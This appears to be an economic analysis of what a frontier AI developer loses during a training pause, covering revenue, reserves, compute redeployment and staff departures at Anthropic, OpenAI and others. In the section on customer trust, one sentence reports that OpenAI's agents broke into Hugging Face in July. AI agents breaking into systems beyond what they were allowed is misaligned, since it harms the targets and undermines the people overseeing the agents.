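A developer can charge a high price for a frontier model while few other models can do the same work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measures how fast that advantage disappears. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or to about a thirteenth of its starting level in a year. At that rate, work that cost $100 when a developer paused would cost $53 three months later and $8 after a year.

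*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 to score 75% on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for a small fraction of the price. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

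A paused developer doesn't have to match the cheapest price, and most developers rarely change the price of a model they already sell. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices of unchanged models fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52%. Developers evidently pass on most of the improvement by selling better models rather than by cutting the price of old ones. A developer without a better model has to either cut its price or lose usage.

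Zhu's estimated price decline of 52% a year is much slower than Roodman's, probably because Roodman follows only the cheapest model at each level. Neither figure is precise. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen during training changed Zhu's estimate by 0.49 log points a year, or two-thirds of its size. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve in 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones, close to Zhu's pace.

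Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens per task. A developer whose customers move to longer tasks may therefore keep its revenue even as its price per token falls.

Anthropic's price list gives an idea of how much less a developer can charge for a model that is no longer the best. According to Sacra, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5.1, $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $10 from Claude Sonnet 5.5. If Anthropic had to sell Fable at the Opus price, it would need two and a half times the usage to earn the same amount.

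Even a developer that keeps releasing models loses some revenue to lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 5% of its second-quarter revenue. Anthropic could offset some of this loss if its new models were cheaper to run, but a paused developer could lower its running costs only through better engineering of its existing models.

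### New customers and forgone growth

New models gain most of their initial users within weeks. In Fradkin's data, this was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google was not then known for leading models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the Chinese company MiniMax went from no usage to substantial traffic in one quarter. Together, Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

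A rival can gain that much by taking growth from the leaders, without taking any of their existing usage. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, open-weight models gained a lot of market share on OpenRouter, but usage of the leading closed models surged too, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

A developer that loses market share can earn far less than if it had kept that share, even while its revenue grows. By Menlo's estimates, Google's sales to businesses rose about 2.3-fold in the year its market share more than halved. If it had kept its share, its sales would have risen 5.4-fold with the market. The difference is worth about three times its 2025 sales.

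The table compares the two losses for a developer that has fallen behind. It uses the 4% monthly loss of existing revenue and assumes that rivals take half of the growth the developer would have had. The amounts are cumulative and measured in months of revenue at the starting level.

| Time behind | Revenue lost | Growth forgone, if revenue would have grown 5% a month | Growth forgone, if revenue would have grown 13.6% a month |
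|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Six months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| One year | 2.7 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

At 5% growth, the existing revenue lost and the growth forgone over a year are about equal. At 13.6%, Anthropic's average in the third quarter, the forgone growth is more than three times the lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month that quarter, so a year behind would cost it roughly $15 billion of existing revenue and $52 billion of growth. The growth figure is probably too high, since few companies can keep growing that fast for another year. The lost profit would be smaller than these lost sales, because a developer with fewer customers spends less on inference.

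### What Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to lose

Anthropic's October prospectus covered its finances up to June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a November amendment added the third quarter. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it has told investors. Dina (2026) collects several reports of these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

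| 2026 | Anthropic: revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin | OpenAI: revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | – | about $5.7 billion | – | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | 19% | $6.7 billion | 18% | −150% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | 15% | $10.0 billion | almost 50% | −109% |

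The adjusted margins leave out pay in shares and, for Anthropic, charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. The revenue gap between the companies is probably a little narrower than reported, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

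Anthropic's profit margin would cover a short decline in revenue. If revenue fell by 4% a month while costs stayed at the third-quarter level, its adjusted profit would disappear after four months, and it would then have to draw on its reserves.

Those reserves come to about $250 billion before fees. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November share sales raised another $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a group of companies that includes Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Anthropic (2026). (The $81 billion reported at its stock market debut did not include extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.)

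The amended filing puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is more than analysts had estimated from the October version. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and about $447.5 billion before 2031.

How long Anthropic's money would last depends on what it buys. The estimates below start from third-quarter revenue, hold non-compute costs constant, and exclude new borrowing and share sales.

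- If revenue fell by 4% a month and Anthropic bought only the compute it has already committed to, its reserves would last almost three years.
- If it also kept increasing its compute spending fourfold a year, as it has been doing, they would last about 20 months.
- If it increased compute spending at that pace while revenue stayed level, they would last about 21 months.

Losing existing customers shortens the last case by only about a month. Lost growth matters far more, because revenue that kept rising at the third quarter's pace would cover the same spending in full. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly argues that Anthropic can recoup the cost of the contracts only if its annual revenue rises to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic could therefore pay for its next training run after several months of falling revenue, but a pause that stopped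 its growth for more than a year would threaten later runs.

OpenAI has no such margin. Its adjusted costs were about $7.0 billion a month in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. It hasn't published its cash balance, but each $50 billion it holds would cover losses at that rate for almost 14 months. If revenue fell by 4% a month, the same money would last between 11 and 12 months. If all its costs tripled over a year, as its compute spending has, the money would last less than seven months.

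These estimates are rough because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cautions. OpenAI's position may also have improved during the quarter. It told investors that it ended September with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion a month over the quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this annualized figure was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. OpenAI needs new investment to pay for its next models whether or not it pauses, and a decline in revenue would make it need that investment a couple of months sooner for every $50 billion it holds.

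### Developers that lost the lead

Several frontier developers have lost the lead, though none yet because of a long pause. Their results give some idea of what happens to revenue afterward.

OpenAI's loss of business customers to Anthropic was the most expensive case, but OpenAI's revenue kept rising. It grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time. If it had grown by 50%, as it did in the next quarter, OpenAI would have earned about $1.8 billion more, which is one estimate of the growth it lost in those three months. A weaker model was only part of the reason. Landymore notes that OpenAI had concentrated on consumers while Anthropic won over companies with its coding tools.

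OpenAI recovered quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for its more recent models and its business products. Bloomberg, as summarized by Dina, also cites aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. 金融界 reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the business side had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. If it brought in just over half for the quarter as a whole, it supplied about three-quarters of the company's growth. OpenAI therefore grew fastest in the business market, where it had lost the most ground.

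This rebound came in the same quarter as OpenAI's August slowdown and the start of its September halt. Customers were responding to models OpenAI had trained months earlier, so the quarter's revenue could hardly have shown what the pauses cost.

Anthropic's growth, by contrast, slowed that quarter. Its percentage growth would have fallen anyway as the company got larger, but it also added $5.4 billion of revenue, down from $6.8 billion added the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks its models had slipped relative to its rivals' in practical use. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But Anthropic still led the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-August with Claude Fable 5.

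Other causes could explain much of the slowdown:

- **Prices:** The $600 million in price cuts and discounts equals about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion difference between the two quarters' increases, although Anthropic may have cut prices in the earlier quarter too.
- **Terms of use:** Mowshowitz mentions problems with how Anthropic retains the data of customers who use Fable.
- **Politics:** Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
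- **Demand:** Usage may be lower in summer, and Williams raises the possibility that the market for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is close to saturation.
- **The pause itself:** Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features for part of the summer.

Most of these events happened at about the same time, so quarterly totals cannot separate their effects. A better test would follow the same customers before and after a rival's release and compare those who could easily switch with those who couldn't. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison but has not published one.

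Usage of open-weight models shows more directly what happens when a developer loses its dominance but keeps releasing models. In early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together handled more than half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2025, no open-weight model handled more than about a quarter. DeepSeek's models still handled the most open-weight tokens over the thirteen months to November 2025, at 14.4 trillion. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's steady releases, and found that open-weight models tend to lose share when their developers stop improving them.

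The effect of falling behind is harder to judge for Meta's Llama. Over the same thirteen months, Meta fell from close behind the frontier to about ten months behind, yet Llama processed 4.0 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, the third-highest total among open-weight families. Fradkin saw no drop in Llama's usage when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. But the total doesn't show how much of the usage came before the disappointing release of Llama 4 that April, and it excludes usage by companies that run Llama on their own machines. Meta's revenue doesn't show the effect either, since it comes almost entirely from advertising.

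Some smaller developers stopped competing at the frontier while they still had plenty of users. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, reported about six million monthly users in March 2024. Later that month Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI software to businesses. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a similar deal with Google that August. It kept its app running but moved away from training its own large models and relied more on other developers' models. Both companies had products that people used every day, but they couldn't match the largest developers' spending on the next generation of models. Neither has published accounts showing its revenue before and after its deal.

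## What a developer can still earn and build during a pause

During a training pause, a developer still has working models, customers who pay for them and a large amount of spare computing capacity. How much it can earn and build depends on which stage it has stopped.

| Work | Pretraining halted | Reinforcement learning halted | Release withheld | All capability research halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
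| Selling existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Building tools and agents around them | Continues | Continues | Continues | Mostly continues |
| Tuning models for an industry | Continues | Continues in simpler forms | Continues | Stops |
| Making inference cheaper | Continues | Continues | Continues | Partly continues |
| Safety and security research | Continues | Partly continues | Continues | Continues |
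| Small experiments | Continues | Partly continues | Continues | Stops |

Some entries in the last column are debatable. Faster inference software lowers the cost of serving customers, but it also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The developer can sell a new coding agent, but its engineers will also use the agent to build the next model.

### Improving a model without new pretraining

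Work done after pretraining can improve a model a great deal. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental model made by applying only reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. It scored 86.7% when researchers took its most common answer from many attempts at each question.

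The software around a model can matter as much. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo simple commands for searching, editing and running code. The model then fixed 12.5% of the software faults in a benchmark, compared with 1.3% when it received some files and had to write the fix in one attempt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed many such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold.

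A developer that paused today should expect smaller gains from these techniques, because all the frontier developers already use them and the easiest gains are gone. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody appears to have published how much a current frontier model improves over six months without new pretraining. A developer that also halts reinforcement learning gives up the most powerful of these techniques.

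Tuning a model for banks or hospitals may please those customers more than a few index points would. But it can also make the developer a competitor of the companies that build on its models, as Anthropic found when its legal product drove away much of Spellbook's spending.

Inference also gets cheaper with newer chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw compute capacity. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents as a year before. A paused developer gets this gain as its new chips arrive, but so do its rivals, which may use it to cut prices.

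### Where the computing power goes

Most of a frontier developer's compute goes to research and training. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of it went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Kahn estimates that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the total if all of that cost was compute. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute and infrastructure, but this is more than the total compute expense, so it probably includes pay and other research costs.

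| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (71%) | about $2 billion (29%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion (73%) | $2.4 billion (27%) |

The first two rows are estimates by Epoch AI, which took the 2025 figures from press reports. OpenAI's split may have changed a lot since 2024.

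The final training runs that produce finished models use only a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives a central estimate of 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, with a likely range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share is similar. The rest pays for experiments, abandoned runs and the production of training data.

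If final runs also take up 12% of Anthropic's research compute, halting them would free about 9% of its total compute on average, though a large run can use far more while it lasts. Halting all research would free almost three-quarters.

Pausing final training runs could free a lot of compute for safety research. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company estimated this 6% share for one week. If Anthropic gave safety research the whole 12% that final runs use, safety compute would triple. Researchers would need enough experiments ready to use it, so staffing could limit the work more than compute does.

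### Selling what training would have used

A developer that is short of capacity can sell the compute that a pause frees. In September, OpenAI had paused some training runs and was turning away new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan for lack of compute. Siddiqui notes that its API and cheaper plans stayed open. Pro subscribers pay a flat fee regardless of use, so they may have brought in the least money per chip.

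According to its accounts, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which suggests how much such capacity could be worth. Extra capacity would earn less than this average, since the company would have to find more buyers or cut prices. But even a sixth of the average would cover the capacity's rent.

Customer demand limits how much a developer can earn by moving compute from research to serving customers. Larsen and Dean illustrate a slowdown in which a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share that serves customers to 51%. The figures are invented, but they imply room for about two and a half times as much customer usage as before. If usage grew as fast as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, customers would take about seven months to fill that capacity. During a pause of a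 few weeks, a developer could probably sell the compute from one halted run much more easily than the compute from its whole research program.

### Which chips and contracts can change use

A developer can switch chips from training to inference more easily than the reverse. Pretraining needs thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, while each copy of a finished model runs on a much smaller group. Anthropic's software for distributing work supports Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. But engineers still have to adapt each model to each kind of chip, and a cluster that holds unreleased models may need stricter security than a public service allows.

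Contracts are less flexible, though Anthropic has more room than its large long-term commitments suggest. About half of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter came from short-term commitments (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. Until then, it could respond to a training halt by letting some short-term contracts lapse and moving their work to the freed chips, which would save money on its most expensive compute.

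The long contracts offer much less relief. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion. Forlini reports that Anthropic's five-year leases for dedicated data centers come to another $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom has promised to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, but that promise protects the lenders. Anthropic would still owe its rent during a pause.

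Anthropic also has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Either side can end at least one of these deals with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. That is too long to help Anthropic in a six-week pause, and the same right lets SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, withdraw the capacity.

OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. How much OpenAI could save during a pause would therefore depend heavily on Microsoft. While chips are scarce, a supplier might agree to take some back and rent them to someone else, but the developer could then struggle to recover them when it resumed.

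### What idle chips cost

By a simple estimate, a $35,000 chip written off evenly loses about $24 of value a day over four years, or about $32 a day over three years. An owner of 100,000 idle chips therefore loses $2.4 million to $3.2 million a day.

The chip price and the write-off period are both uncertain. The price leaves out the building, the cooling and the network that connects the chips. Some companies write their chips off over six years, which lowers the daily loss to $16 per chip. Switching a chip off saves a few dollars a day in electricity, but the chip still loses value as better ones come out.

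A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would owe rent even on idle ones. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, one chip costs $60 a day and 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day. Even that is a small part of what a frontier developer spends on compute. Anthropic's third-quarter bill averages about $108 million a day. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day.

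The table compares these costs with each company's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $184 million a day at Anthropic and $109 million at OpenAI. It uses the 9% share for final training runs at both companies and the latest estimate of each company's research share.

| What stands idle | Anthropic: cost per day | Share of daily revenue | OpenAI: cost per day | Share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
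| 100,000 owned chips | $2.4–3.2 million | 1–2% | $2.4–3.2 million | 2–3% |
| 100,000 rented chips | $6 million | 3% | $6 million | 6% |
| Compute for final training runs | about $10 million | 5% | about $12 million | 11% |
| All research and training compute | about $79 million | 43% | about $97 million | 90% |

If the machines for Anthropic's delayed pretraining run stood idle for six weeks, they would cost about $400 million, or a little over 2% of a quarter's revenue. A run that used three times the average share would raise this to $1.2 billion. Anthropic can probably avoid much of this loss by using the machines for its other research, which continues during the pause.

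OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September cost at most about $1.1 billion, a figure that assumes all its research compute stood idle. The real cost must have been well below that, since the halt covered only the newest generation of models.

### The months when Anthropic withheld Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and decided not to sell it openly. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards. Until then, for about two months, most customers could buy only Anthropic's weaker models.

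Revenue grew quickly anyway. The table shows the company's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. The first and last figures come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the middle two come from inter.capital.

| Period in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Approximate increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to early April | $9 billion to $30 billion | $7 billion |
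| Early April to late May, with Mythos restricted | $30 billion to $47 billion | $10 billion |
| Late May to the end of July, with Fable 5 on sale from June | $47 billion to $65 billion | $9 billion |

Growth didn't jump once Fable 5 went on sale, as it should have if the restriction had held sales back severely. This suggests that a developer can withhold its best model for two months and still grow very fast. Anthropic was not even first on the Epoch Capabilities Index during those months.

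This growth can't be attributed to the restriction, however. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, before it announced Mythos. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) links the company's success this year to Claude Code, which customers could buy throughout. Anthropic was also looking for more compute to meet demand, so it might not have been able to offer a larger model to everyone in April.

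Anthropic has not published what it earned from the organizations that used Mythos, and nobody knows how much more it would have earned from an open release. The case is also weak evidence about a training pause, because Anthropic withheld a model it had already finished and had a version ready to sell two months later. A developer that stops training may have nothing comparable to release when it resumes.

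### Whether customers reward caution

Customers may trust a developer more if it gives up money for safety. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose, and its revenue kept growing rapidly. But that dispute didn't change the product for other customers, whereas a long pause makes a developer's product worse relative to its rivals'. Customers who admire the decision to pause could still leave for a better product.

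Mythos affected how officials saw the risks of AI. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Her response shows that restricting Mythos drew attention to the dangers of AI, but not that it persuaded anyone to buy Claude.

OpenAI's third quarter is evidence against a large trust effect. Its revenue grew by almost 50% that quarter, even though its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If many customers cared strongly about a developer's safety record, they would likely have left then. Some may have stayed because OpenAI responded by pausing, but its newer models and lower prices are simpler explanations.

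Caution can also put customers off. Mowshowitz counts data retention among Fable's problems. Retained data can help a developer detect misuse, but a bank or law firm may not want its supplier to keep it.

A small increase in sales from greater trust could make up for the revenue lost in a pause. Suppose Anthropic spent three months behind a rival and lost existing revenue at 4% a month. A 2% increase in revenue over the following year would make up for that loss, and an increase of about 5% would also cover the forgone growth, assuming its recent pace. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect from total sales. Anthropic could look for it by asking customers why they signed or renewed contracts and comparing the answers from before and after its November announcement.

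## Whether staff leave a developer that stops training

Researchers can react to a pause faster than customers can, because they hear of it first and rivals are always hiring. Only a few people have the experience to train a frontier model, so losing even some could hold a developer back after it resumes training. No developer is known to have lost researchers because of a pause, but researchers have left companies that fell behind, and others have left companies they thought were moving too fast.

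### What pulls researchers away and what holds them

A researcher who specializes in pretraining has less to do at a company that has stopped it. Many researchers chose industry over academia to work on the strongest models, and a rival that keeps training can still offer that. Frontier developers also pay their staff partly in shares, which could lose value if investors think the pause will make the company fall behind. A rival can offer cash, or shares that haven't fallen.

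Shares also give employees a reason to stay, because they are earned in installments over several years and anyone who leaves gives up the unearned part. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). On a common four-year schedule, someone who has been there nine months has earned less than a fifth of their first grant. Most of Anthropic's staff would probably give up a lot by leaving now, unless a new employer compensated them for the lost shares.

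Anthropic also tries to hire people who would accept a pause. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly said they would not be happy. Candidates have a reason to sound more devoted than they are, but people hired this way are unlikely to be surprised by a six-week delay. Researchers can also do useful safety work while their own projects wait.

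Anthropic's stock market listing weakened a financial reason for its staff to stay. Employees of a private company can seldom sell their shares freely, which gives them a reason to stay until it lists. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company. Current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares that day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the next day's closing price of $88.30, those shares were worth about $28 billion. That is more than $5 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 current employees, although former employees own some of the shares.

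Another 1.3 billion shares become available for sale on four dates between December 15 and February 2. Anthropic's delayed pretraining run is due to start in the same period. If many staff leave this winter, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they left because of the pause or because they could sell their shares.

A listing also gives unvested shares a public price. Employees can see within hours how a pause has affected their pay, and a rival can work out what it would cost to replace their shares. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its November delay, so the delay gave staff no immediate financial reason to leave.

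### How often researchers change employers

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still with each developer after two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that these employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023. More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each developer hired for every one who left.

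| Developer | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Both data sets rely on public information, which is often incomplete, and SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company. The last column also depends more on how fast a company hires than on how many people leave. A simple formula separates the two:

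**Departures per year, as a share of starting staff = yearly growth in headcount ÷ (hires per departure − 1)**

Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. With these growth rates, the formula gives yearly departures of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These figures are rough because they combine several years' growth with one year's hiring, but they are not far from SignalFire's 11% and 18%.

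At that pace, Anthropic would hire about 159 people a year for every 100 it started with and lose seven. If a pause discouraged one recruit in ten, the company would hire 16 fewer people, more than twice the number who ordinarily leave. A developer this dependent on hiring should therefore worry more about losing recruits than about losing current staff.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Part of this gap arose because DeepMind had many long-serving staff and Anthropic was a fashionable young company. But Anthropic kept hiring quickly during the two years when it did not lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it evidently did not need the top-ranked model to attract researchers.

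Few of Anthropic's staff left for more money in 2025, by the company's own account. That summer Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to join a new group called Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and said that employees were staying anyway. But Anthropic's shares were rising fast, so staff who turned Meta down may not have been giving up money.

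### Developers that fell behind

The clearest sign that researchers care about a company's position comes from Google DeepMind. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about twelve people for every one who left. This summer, when its best model was between four and five months behind the leader, it hired two for every one who left. Five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race, but also to large cash offers and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed.

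Google had also restricted what researchers could publish and moved people from open-ended science to its Gemini models. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". A paused developer might even appeal to such people if it used the pause for research that product deadlines usually crowd out.

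Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share is surprising because its models were further behind than Google's. Meta had spent heavily on recruitment after the disappointing release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and two engineers joined it for each one who left in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). A company with enough money can therefore recruit staff even after a disappointing release. But the new staff did not quickly restore Meta's position, and it was still about six months behind the frontier in August 2026.

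Famous departures can make an ordinary rate of attrition look alarming. Zeki counts 13 departures from DeepMind among the 29 people who wrote its 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is about 11% a year, slightly below SignalFire's estimate for DeepMind as a whole. However, the people who left this summer were unusually senior. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

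A small company is less able to absorb such losses. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Six months later it lost Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and other researchers, most of them to OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Accounts of Zoph's exit are disputed, so it is hard to tell how far the departures reflected the company's progress. They do show that a group of colleagues can leave suddenly, even when a company has raised $2 billion. Thinking Machines survived, and its chief scientist, John Schulman, was still there in July 2026.

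### Researchers who want to slow down

A developer that refuses to slow down can also lose staff, and some of them may start a rival. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mention personal conflicts. Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, so this was probably OpenAI's most expensive loss of staff.

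Anthropic has since lost a researcher for a similar reason. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic had already paused some of its training for several weeks that summer, which evidently did not reassure him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning but defended Anthropic's efforts, so staff who agree with the company's critics do not necessarily leave.

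*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition for an international framework to slow AI development, is a broader sign of what staff want. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. Many of the people a paused developer would least like to lose have thus said publicly that they want the ability to slow down.

But the petition does not ask any company to stop alone, and someone who favors a shared slowdown might still leave an employer that paused while its rivals continued. Signing also carried little professional risk, since Altman, according to Axios, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The 1,200 or so signatories make up at most about 6% of the people Zeki follows, and the views of the rest are unknown.

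When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. If he is right, a pause could help Anthropic hire, but rivals would have a reason to copy whatever attracted the recruits, which would shrink the advantage.

Mowshowitz doubts that candidates always mean what they say. Some may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false idea of how important the practice is. Comparing how many candidates accepted offers before and after November would be a better test, but Anthropic has not published those figures.

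### Departures since the 2026 pauses

Nobody appears to have published a count of departures from OpenAI since its August and September halts. The known cases are too few and too varied to suggest that the halts caused them. Ruochen Wang, who led work on ChatGPT's voice feature, has left and returned to China, according to 凤凰网科技's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026). Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist whose move to OpenAI became known in late May, announced on November 3 that he was leaving to explore new directions.

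The Chinese report links these exits to a difficult month at OpenAI. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, the company's finances were under pressure, and Anthropic had just completed a record stock market listing. A widely read post called morale at OpenAI terrible, but its author was repeating what a friend had said. At SignalFire's rate, about 17 of every 1,000 OpenAI employees would leave in an ordinary month, so two well-known people leaving in November is not a mass departure.

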